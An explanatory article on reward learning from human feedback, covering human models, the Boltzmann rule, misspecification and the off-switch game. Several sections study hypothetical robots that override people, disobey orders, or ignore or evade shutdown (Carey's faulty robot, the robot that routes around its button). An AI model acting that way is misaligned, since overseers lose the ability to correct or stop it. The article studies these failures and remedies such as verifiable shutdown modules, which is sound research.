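# Why learning from human feedback does not guarantee that an agent does what people want: misspecified human models

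## How does a machine work out what people want from their feedback?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses a person's behaviour or judgements to estimate what they want, and then acts on the estimate. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Nobody knows how to express "a well-scrambled egg" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough attempt will often cook badly even though it scores well on that function. But most people can recognise a good scrambled egg, and many can make one.

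Inferring what a person wants from what they do requires an assumption about how the two are related. This assumption is the *human model* (called a "behavioural model" or "preference model" in some papers). Despite decades of research on human decisions, nobody has a fully correct one.

### A robot, a rug and a charging dock

Suppose a household robot has to cross a room to its charging dock. The floor is a grid of squares. The square the robot stands on is its *state*, and a move up, down, left or right is an *action*. The dock is four squares to the right, and a rug covers the second and third squares on the way. The robot can drive straight over the rug in four moves, or go around it in six by moving up a row, along and back down.

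A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next: on a polished floor, "right" might move the robot one square nine times in ten and leave its wheels spinning the tenth. (In the sums below the wheels always grip.)

The *reward function* gives each move a number for how good it is. Suppose the owner's wishes amount to −1 for every move, because waiting is tedious, a further −2 for every move onto the rug, and +10 for reaching the dock. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over the whole trip. The straight route earns 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 and the detour earns 10 − 6 = 4, so an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest expected return, takes the detour. The sum over part of the trip is a *partial return*, which is −6 for the two moves across the rug.

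Later rewards often count for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the ten points for docking shrink to about 7.3 on the fourth move and 5.9 on the sixth, which makes the detour less worthwhile. The rug calculations leave out discounting. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, dynamics, a starting point, a reward function and a discount factor. It is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error to raise its return.

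In reward learning, the reward function is missing from that list. Suppose the robot's designers know everything except how much the owner minds wheels on the rug, which is a penalty of w per square. The straight route is worth 6 − 2w and the detour is worth 4. The detour is therefore better by 2w − 2, so the robot should go round if w is above 1.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

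The owner could reveal w in several ways. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes three for a person teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair. The person can give a demonstration by guiding the arm through the whole task, a correction by pushing or twisting it to fix part of its motion, or a preference by ranking its performances.

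Learning from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In a large early application, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected satellite-navigation traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They treated over 300,000 road segments as states and estimated how many extra seconds drivers would accept to avoid a hard left turn or a mile of local road. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

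Demonstrations are no use when the person can't perform the task. Few people could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues instead showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer. One neural network learned a reward function from the answers while a second learned a policy that scored well on it. The contractors went on to compare new clips of that policy. About an hour of feedback was enough to train the backflip. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and the clips are called *segments* of behaviour.

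A machine can also infer what people want from their corrections. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) worked with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug to a table while a person sits nearby. If the arm holds the mug too high, the person pushes it down. The robot compares the path the person seems to be asking for with the path it had planned, and shifts its estimate of the reward towards whatever the push increased, such as closeness to the table. The timing of a correction can be informative too. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned 876 corrections by 120 people into pairs of better and worse behaviour. Some pairs came from how people changed the motion. Others came from the run-up to the intervention, on the hypothesis that people saw the robot's behaviour getting worse before they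 stepped in. Wang and Fitzgerald note that a correction shows only that the new path is better than the one it replaced. The new path may be a tolerable recovery that is still far from what the person would most like.

Inferring reward from any of this requires a human model. Suppose the owner steers the robot round the rug. If owners always take the best route, then w is above 1. If this owner was pressing buttons at random, w could be anything. If the owner had the controls backwards and meant to go straight, w is probably below 1. Losey and colleagues make the same point about the arm: if the designer assumes that every possible push is equally probable whatever the person's goal, the arm treats a push as a disturbance and goes back to its old path as soon as the person lets go. For comparisons, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward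 functions*, write down the quantity that reward learners minimise and observe that it is under-specified until someone says how probable each preference is under each reward function.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all these kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, where each option corresponds to some behaviour of the robot. For a comparison, the options are the two clips. For a demonstration, they are all the paths the person could have shown, and for a correction, all the pushes the person could have given. Someone who presses an off switch chooses "what the robot did so far, then nothing" over "what the robot was about to do". In most of these cases the designer has to guess the set, because nobody laid the options out in front of the person.

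### The Boltzmann rule

What remains is to say how people choose from the set. The usual assumption is that better options are likelier, but not certain. If option c has return G(c), the probability of choosing it is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta G(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta G(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and β says how sharply the person discriminates between them. At β = 0 the person picks blindly. As β grows, the person comes ever closer to picking the best option every time. Someone whose choices follow this rule is *Boltzmann-rational*, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same shape.

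A person who follows the Boltzmann rule chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, rather than to the reward itself. If the detour is worth 4 and the straight route 2, choosing in proportion to reward would mean taking the detour two-thirds of the time, while the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives 88%. The exponential also gives valid probabilities when rewards are negative. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

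With two options A and B, and β set to 1, the rule simplifies to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

or, put another way, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the difference in return. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Christiano and colleagues use it with partial returns, undiscounted, and compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

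The machine can now calculate the penalty for a rug square, w, from the owner's answers. If the owner compares clips of the two routes many times and chooses the detour 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the gap in return is 1. Since the gap is 2w − 2, the penalty is 1.5. If the owner chooses the detour 88% of the time, the gap is 2 and the penalty is 2.

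| Share of picks for the detour | Odds | Gap in return | Implied cost of a rug square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 to 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 99.3% | 148 to 1 | 5 | 3.5 |

The 73% owner and the 88% owner agree about which route is better. They differ only in how often they pick the worse one, and the learner uses that rate to measure how much each of them minds the rug. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann noise determine the reward more precisely than unlimited comparisons without errors, because error-free answers show only which option is better, not by how much. An owner who always picked the detour would show only that w is above 1. A learner that still assumed the Boltzmann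 rule would keep raising its estimate of w without limit. According to the paper, the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

The Boltzmann rule has more than one version for demonstrations, so a designer who chooses it must also choose which version to use. Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential to whole routes. Others apply it at each junction, to the return a driver could expect from taking a given turn and then driving optimally. If three routes from A to B are equally good and two of them share their first stretch, the whole-route version gives each route a third of the traffic, while the junction version gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the other two.

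### Maximum likelihood

The arithmetic was easy because there was only one unknown and one pair of clips. The general method, *maximum-likelihood* reward inference, computes how probable the person's choices would be under each candidate reward function and selects the candidate that makes them most probable.

Suppose the owner compares the two routes 100 times and picks the detour 73 times. Under w = 1.5, each pick of the detour has probability 0.731 and each pick of the straight route 0.269, so this exact run of answers has probability 0.731⁷³ × 0.269²⁷. Any exact run of 100 answers is very improbable, but this one is about 4,300 times more probable under w = 1.5 than under w = 2, and about 59,000 times more probable than under w = 1, so the learner settles on 1.5.

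With a neural network in place of w the principle is the same. Programmers work with logarithms, which turn the long product into a sum, and flip the sign so as to have something to minimise:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log P_{\hat r}(\text{preferred segment over the other})$$

Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower this loss, called the cross-entropy. A Bayesian learner instead keeps a probability for every candidate reward function and updates them all after each answer. The first approach, maximum likelihood, is more common because it scales better to large problems, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

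### Where the rule came from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option form of the rule in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked on the same model in the 1920s. The version for any number of options is named after Roger Shepard and R. Duncan Luce, whose work on it dates from 1957 and 1959. Luce based the theory on the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. If the robot has a third route worth 1, the three shares become roughly 84%, 11% and 4%, but the odds of choosing the detour over the straight route are still 7.4 to 1. Economists and psychologists adopted the rule as a general account of choice, and AI researchers borrowed it from them.

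Early inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally, but real people don't. Ziebart and colleagues note that when demonstrations are imperfect, there is often no reward function that makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The Boltzmann rule treats a slip as an unlikely event, so the learner can still infer a reward. Ziebart and colleagues also justified the rule on principle. Among all the probability distributions over routes that reproduce the drivers' average mileage on each type of road and their average number of turns, they chose the one with *maximum entropy*, which adds no assumptions beyond those averages. That distribution has the exponential form of the Boltzmann rule. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule in a similar way for a person who aims, on average, to come within some margin of the best option. A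 wider margin gives a lower β. The rule also has a computational advantage when the reward is a weighted sum of features on a road map with no random outcomes. The likelihood then has a single peak, so a program can find the maximum by repeatedly adjusting the weights to increase the likelihood.

These arguments are about what to assume when one knows little, and they aren't based on observations of how people choose. Knox and colleagues have since found a rival rule that predicts people's comparisons better.

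### Ambiguous data and wrong models

Reward inference can fail even when the human model is perfect. Suppose the designers also don't know s, the penalty for a move. The gap between the routes is now 2w − 2s, so if an owner picks the detour 73% of the time, the designers can infer only that the rug penalty w exceeds s by 0.5. A rug penalty of 1.5 with a move penalty of 1 fits, and so does 4.5 with 4, or 0.6 with 0.1. A robot that settled on 0.6 and 0.1 would take a much longer detour to avoid a rug than one that settled on 4.5 and 4. Even ten million more comparisons of the same two routes would not show which pair is right. The comparison also gives no information about the ten points for docking, because both routes end at the dock.

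This problem is called *non-identifiability*. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data from a correct human model would determine it, up to differences that do not affect optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell treated non-identifiability as a key issue in 2000. In an extreme case, if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward function is consistent with any demonstration. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Resolving the ambiguity requires a different kind of data. In the rug example, one comparison between a short bare-floor route and a longer one would determine s. Cao and colleagues show that if a demonstrator acts with a suitable kind of randomness, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can also identify the reward.

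*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines a human model as misspecified when f, the process the learner assumes turns a person's reward function into behaviour, differs from g, the process that actually does. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function that produces the same behaviour under f as the person's reward function produces under g, but the function it finds is not guaranteed to be the person's own.

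Christiano and colleagues ran into a mild case. They expected human raters to have some constant chance of error, however obvious the right answer, so they built in a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Suppose an owner errs this way and has an heirloom rug, so that w is 11 and the gap between the routes is 20. When paying attention, this owner almost always picks the detour. Random answers split evenly, so the straight route still gets 5% of the picks. From the 95% who favor the detour, a learner with the plain Boltzmann rule infers a gap of about 2.9 and estimates w at just under 2.5. In the next room, where sparing two squares of rug takes six extra moves, it drives over the heirloom. More comparisons would only make it more confident in its estimate, so correcting the error requires a better human model.

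Researchers have mostly studied partial identifiability and misspecification separately. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues assume that the data come from the process the learner's model describes, and leave misspecification to later work. To study misspecification alone, Hong and colleagues assume that the reward is identifiable. Skalse and Abate (2024) study both problems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Since no realistic human model will be free of error, they ask whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

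"Slight" needs a measure, and the one Hong and colleagues use is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. In plain words, it is how much worse, on average, the model predicts a person's choices than the true probabilities would. If the person chooses option c with probability p(c) and the model gives it probability q(c), then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p(c) \log \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the person ever does something the model rules out. Swapping p and q generally changes the divergence. Hong and colleagues average over the person's actual behavior, because the data come from that behavior.

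If the true gap between the routes is 2, the inattentive owner picks the detour 84% of the time, while the plain Boltzmann rule predicts 88%, and the divergence is about 0.006. With the heirloom, the gap is 20, and the rule predicts that the owner will pick the straight route about twice in a billion comparisons. The owner actually picks it once in twenty, and the divergence is 0.8. The owner is equally inattentive in both cases, so the size of the model's error depends on the situation and the reward. Hong and colleagues therefore summarize the divergence in two ways. One is the worst divergence over all situations and all candidate rewards. The other is the average over the situations the person actually visits, calculated at the person's true reward.

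## Why does following feedback not ensure that the machine does what people want?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that engineers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

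Such a machine has a reason to accept correction. If its owner reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine's next action would have been bad for the owner. Since its only aim is the owner's good, it should let the owner press the switch. Each choice the owner makes also improves its estimate of what they want. If this reasoning holds, a designer can start with a poor guess about the goal and rely on feedback to correct it.

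*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) treats learning what a person wants as a game between a human and a robot, now called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. To play optimally, it needs to track only the current state and its current belief about the reward. In plain inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it should learn to bring that person coffee, because it is rewarded for satisfying the human's preferences.

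### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the case for such a robot runs like this:

1. The person has a reward function, and the robot's only aim is to maximise it.
2. The robot's prior gives some probability to the person's true reward function.
3. The person's choices depend on the reward function in the way the robot's human model describes.
4. So each choice, on average, moves the robot's belief towards the true reward function.
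5. So while the robot is unsure, it does better by letting the person decide than by acting on its own guess.

Step 3 assumes that the human model is correct, and both conclusions depend on that assumption. In deciding whether to defer, the robot uses the model both to interpret what the person has done so far and to predict how well the person will decide if asked.

The other premises have critics too. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which reward function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one at all. Russell's claim that a robot in an assistance game will have non-negative value to people depends on a condition about the prior's bias and its "support", the set of reward functions to which the prior gives nonzero probability.

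The argument holds even if the person is not rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games that also drops the requirement of human rationality. A robot could learn perfectly well from someone who always did the opposite of what they wanted, provided it knew they behaved this way.

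Conversely, a perfectly rational person can still behave differently from what a reasonable human model predicts. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items and then a robot makes a large batch. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two of either item or one of each, while the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. Someone with θ = 0.52 who ignores the robot will make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot will then make 90 paperclips, worth about 47, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. A person who wants to teach the robot should therefore make one of each, losing 0.04 now to gain about 3 later. So two paperclips are evidence of a θ above 0.5 if the person is ignoring the robot, and above about 0.55 if the person is teaching it, and the designer has to guess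 which the person is doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot.

### Why more feedback does not help

More feedback may not correct a robot whose human model is slightly wrong. In the heirloom rug example, a learner that did not allow for the owner's random answers estimated the rug penalty w at just under 2.5 instead of 11. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 2.9 after 100 comparisons and from 2.43 to 2.52 after 10,000, so the extra feedback narrows the interval around the wrong value.

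The econometrician Halbert White worked out the general rule in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). When the model is wrong, the maximum-likelihood estimate still settles on a definite value as the data accumulate, but this may or may not be the right value for the quantity the analyst cares about. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation. Write p for the person's true choice probabilities, and q with subscript r for the probabilities that the human model predicts if the reward function is r. As answers accumulate, the average log-likelihood per answer approaches

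$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log q_r] = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_r)$$

where the averages run over the choices the person really makes. The first term on the right is the same for every reward function. The reward function with the highest likelihood is therefore the one with the lowest KL divergence, which is to say the one whose predictions fit best. If the human model is correct, the person's own reward function has a divergence of zero, so the learner ends up with that function or with one that predicts the same choices. If the model is wrong, some other reward function may fit better, and the learner will end up with that one instead. The formula does not tell us how far it will be from the person's own.

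The best-fitting reward function can also depend on which comparisons the person is asked to make. In the next room, avoiding two squares of rug takes six extra moves, so the gap in reward between the routes is 2w − 6. The heirloom's owner still picks the detour 95% of the time there. Comparisons from that room alone lead the learner to a w of about 4.5, and an equal mixture of comparisons from both rooms leads it to about 4.1, both far below 11.

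Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, compares using a misspecified model to fitting a straight line to a curve. The line's slope depends on which part of the curve the points come from, however many points there are. This problem differs from overfitting, where a model picks up noise because it has too little data.

A Bayesian learner does not fare better. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the learner's belief concentrates near the candidates with the lowest divergence from the truth, whether or not the truth is among them. Its error bars are no safeguard either. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) states that when the model is wrong, the share of cases in which a Bayesian's 95% range contains the truth can be arbitrarily far from 95%. This matters for Russell's proposal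 because the robot defers only while it is unsure, and when its model of people is wrong, feedback makes it sure of something false.

### Good predictions and wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argue in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot's human model may predict what somebody will do nearly all the time and still be wrong about what they want. Values are *latent*, meaning that nobody observes them directly. Training rewards the learner for predicting actions, so it favors the right values only to the extent that they improve those predictions.

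Their simplest example is a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if a small flaw makes it wrong on two days, it scores 98%. A designer who chose the more accurate model would then pick the one that has the person's values wrong. A robot using that model would have no reason to offer a shortcut to the goal.

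Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is detailed enough for a model that understands people's motives to predict it better. Someone studying for an exam, for example, studies differently from someone who likes reading textbooks, and a model that understood the exam could predict those differences. They find this reasonable, but reply that researchers have had similar hopes before and been disappointed. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet language models that treated text as little more than a chain of words had predicted the next word better than models built on trees. A simpler model can predict better even when a more complicated one is closer to the actual mechanism.

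They also ran a simulation in which Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and a learner has to infer how much Alice values having it done. One learner assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. A rational person would write the paper on day one or never, so after watching Alice relax for six days, this learner was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When Alice finally wrote it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate effort, watched the same nine days and never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

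The first learner had predicted well up to day six or seven, when its mistake would have mattered most. An assistant acting on the learner's estimate at that point might have cleared the paper off Alice's calendar.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces deference to a single decision. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or tell a person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Only the person knows what the action is worth.

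Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If the robot waits for a person who never makes mistakes, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes, because it gives the robot free and reliable information, which at worst leaves its decision unchanged.

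Now let the person press the wrong button with probability e. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a method for calculating the value of waiting for any belief and any rate of human error. Here it comes to

$$0.9 \times (1-e) \times 10 \;-\; 0.1 \times e \times 10 \;=\; 9 - 10e$$

This is above 8 only if e is below 10%, so the robot waits only if it believes the person errs less than 10% of the time.

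Suppose the person errs 9% of the time, but the error rate in the robot's human model is 11%. The robot calculates that waiting is worth 7.9 and overrides the person, although waiting would have been worth 8.1. Overriding avoids mistaken stops that would have lost 0.81 on average, but it also forgoes correct stops that would have prevented an average loss of 0.91. The net loss is only 0.1, so an error this small and this close to the threshold does little damage on average.

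Much more damage comes from false confidence about the action itself. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, and p is above one half, the condition for waiting simplifies to e < 1 − p. The robot waits only if it thinks that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. For a person who errs 5% of the time, and a robot that knows this, the values are:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
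|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Wait |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.49 | Act |

A robot that has learned from a lot of feedback under a wrong human model may well be 99% sure that an action is good. If such actions are actually good only 60% of the time, the robot loses an average of 3.5 per action by not waiting for the person, though it calculates that it gains 0.4. It will override the person even if its estimate of their reliability is exactly right.

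In the extreme case, a robot that is certain what the action is worth will wait for a person's decision only if that person never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studied several other forms of imperfect human rationality and likewise found that a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

A machine is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also say that the robot's deference depends on both its uncertainty and the assumption that the person is good at choosing what they prefer. They left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

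### Should a robot ever disobey?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and decides whether to follow it. A robot that always obeys repeats all the person's mistakes, but one that infers the person's reward from the whole history of orders can sometimes recognize that the latest one is a mistake. Milli and colleagues proved that if the second robot has the right model and makes the best use of it, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. It becomes fully obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. The more erratic the person, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, although it also takes longer to learn.

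They then gave the robot wrong models. The first error was in β, the parameter in the Boltzmann rule that represents how noisy the person is. This error was harmless for a robot that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, because a wrong β multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor and so leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It can harm a fully Bayesian robot, because β determines how far that robot trusts the orders over its prior. The Bayesian robot is therefore more fragile when the model is imperfect, although it is optimal when the model is perfect.

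The second error was in the robot's model of what the person cares about. Simulated people chose among ten actions according to ten features, and the robot's model had either too few features or too many. With extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the true model, and in the long run it still gained as much as possible from its autonomy. With features missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. When the person gave an order because of something the robot could not represent, the robot took the order for a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features and, for now, on the side of obedience.

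*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a stronger example, in which nothing the person does can help. A robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that replaces the minus with a plus. That robot calculates the risky path's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the person's orders can teach the robot the value of θ but can't give it a reason to stop.

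There is a one in twenty chance that the robot has the error and θ is 1, in which case the person loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and everything else can add at most 1.45. Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the faulty robot ignores because it expects to do better by continuing.

The theorems about deference do not cover this robot because they assume its beliefs about θ and the reward are correct. Carey's programmer made the mistake in the reward formula, not the human model, but Carey argues that many kinds of misspecification could have similar effects. A robot whose human model swapped yes and no would treat every order to stop as evidence that it should continue.

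### Proposed remedies

Whether making these robots less sure of themselves helps in the off-switch game depends on what they are unsure about. More uncertainty about e doesn't help if the robot's average estimate stays the same, because the value of waiting, 9 − 10e, is linear in e and so depends only on that average. A robot that thinks e is equally likely to be 5% or 17% overrides the person just as readily as one that is certain e is 11%.

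Uncertainty about the reward makes the robot more deferential. If a designer lowers the robot's confidence in the action from 90% to 80%, the robot will wait for anyone who errs less than 20% of the time. But suppose the action is in fact good 90% of the time and the person errs 15% of the time. Waiting is then worth 7.5 and acting is worth 8, so the added caution loses 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this trade-off more generally. Their robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and extra caution reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Carey doubts that designers could get the uncertainty right in any case. The robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and since no computer can reason over all possible worlds and values, the designers would have to use approximations, which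 can also contain mistakes.

Another remedy is to check whether the model fits before trusting it. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey all of the first ten orders and used them to test its model. After seeing one order, a maximum-likelihood robot should almost always be able to find a reward function that makes that order the best choice. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something the person cares about, and it should go on obeying. In simulations, the robot that made this check did better than the one that didn't when features were missing, and no worse when the features were complete.

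Carey describes a robot that passes the check and still acts badly. Suppose the robot's sensors cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it gives both the same label. The person always chooses the good action, so the robot is right every time it predicts that the person will do the same again. It passes the check, takes over, and performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore shutdown orders while appearing to predict them perfectly.

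The heirloom rug is a milder case of the same problem. With comparisons from the first room only, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the owner will pick the detour 95% of the time, which matches what the owner does, so a check of fit would find nothing wrong. With comparisons from both rooms, the best-fitting rule predicts 99.8% in one and 90% in the other, while the owner picks the detour 95% of the time in both. A few hundred answers would be enough to reveal the mismatch. This supports Steinhardt's suggestion to ask for good predictions across a wide range of situations, including ones that differ greatly from the training data. Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train for this, since nobody observes what people would have done in situations that never arose. Even a check that works shows only that the human model is wrong. It does not supply a better model, and behaviour alone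 cannot in general separate a person's values from their biases.

Carey would rather the off switch not depend on the robot's beliefs. If the faulty robot has a hard-coded rule to shut down on command, the person can order the safe path first and shutdown second. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the button works, it will take that route, and the expected value is negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes working robots shut down as well. Carey's preferred design is a small module that can override everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The robot would also have a slight incentive to keep the module in place, even when much of the rest of its programming is wrong.

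*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines *shutdown instructability*, which requires the robot to follow shutdown instructions without improperly influencing the person who gives them, and proves that a robot with this property benefits the person and leaves them in control. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve a human's interests, and offers a way to modify an agent with any goal so that it accepts shutdown. A dependable switch would limit the harm from a wrongly learned reward, but someone would still have to notice that the reward was wrong.

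## Do people choose in proportion to cumulative reward?

The Boltzmann rule doesn't specify how to value a segment that starts and stops in the middle of a task. Christiano and colleagues used its partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment, and most later work has too, as Assmus, Zhang and Ying note in *SP3O* (2026). In 2022 Knox and colleagues argued that people instead judge a segment by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. They found that regret predicted real choices better than partial return did.

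### Two ways to score a segment

The partial-return model is the Bradley–Terry model applied to the partial returns of segments A and B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_A r - \sum_B r\Big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the household robot is on bare floor, where each move has a reward of −1. In segment A it drives two squares towards its dock, and in segment B it drives two squares away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that the owner will pick each one half the time, but few owners would be indifferent.

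To calculate regret, we need the *state value* V*(s), the highest return the robot can expect from state s onwards. If nothing happens by chance, the regret of a segment that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_L is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum r + V^*(s_L)\Big)$$

The first term is what the robot could have earned from the start. The bracket is what it did earn, plus what it can still earn. A robot d squares from the dock has a state value of 10 − d. After two moves away, it has paid 2 and has a state value of 8 − d, so its regret is 4: two wasted moves and two more to undo them. The robot that drove towards the dock has a regret of 0. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when every action in the segment was optimal. The regret model keeps the Boltzmann form and changes what goes into it:

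$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

It predicts that the owner will prefer the approaching robot 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues describe two cars moving fast near a brick wall. One heads for the wall, and the segment ends just before an unavoidable crash. The other is about to crash but turns and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape. The first segment has a partial return of 0 and the second has −5, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first 99% of the time. But the partial return leaves out the values of the states where a segment starts and ends. The first car started in a safe state worth 0 and ended in a state worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second started in a state where a scrape was the best possible outcome, and it ended safe, so its regret is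 0.

When actions have random outcomes, the formula above would treat bad luck as a bad decision. The general version uses Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return. They also have positive regret, because the ticket was worth less on average than it cost.

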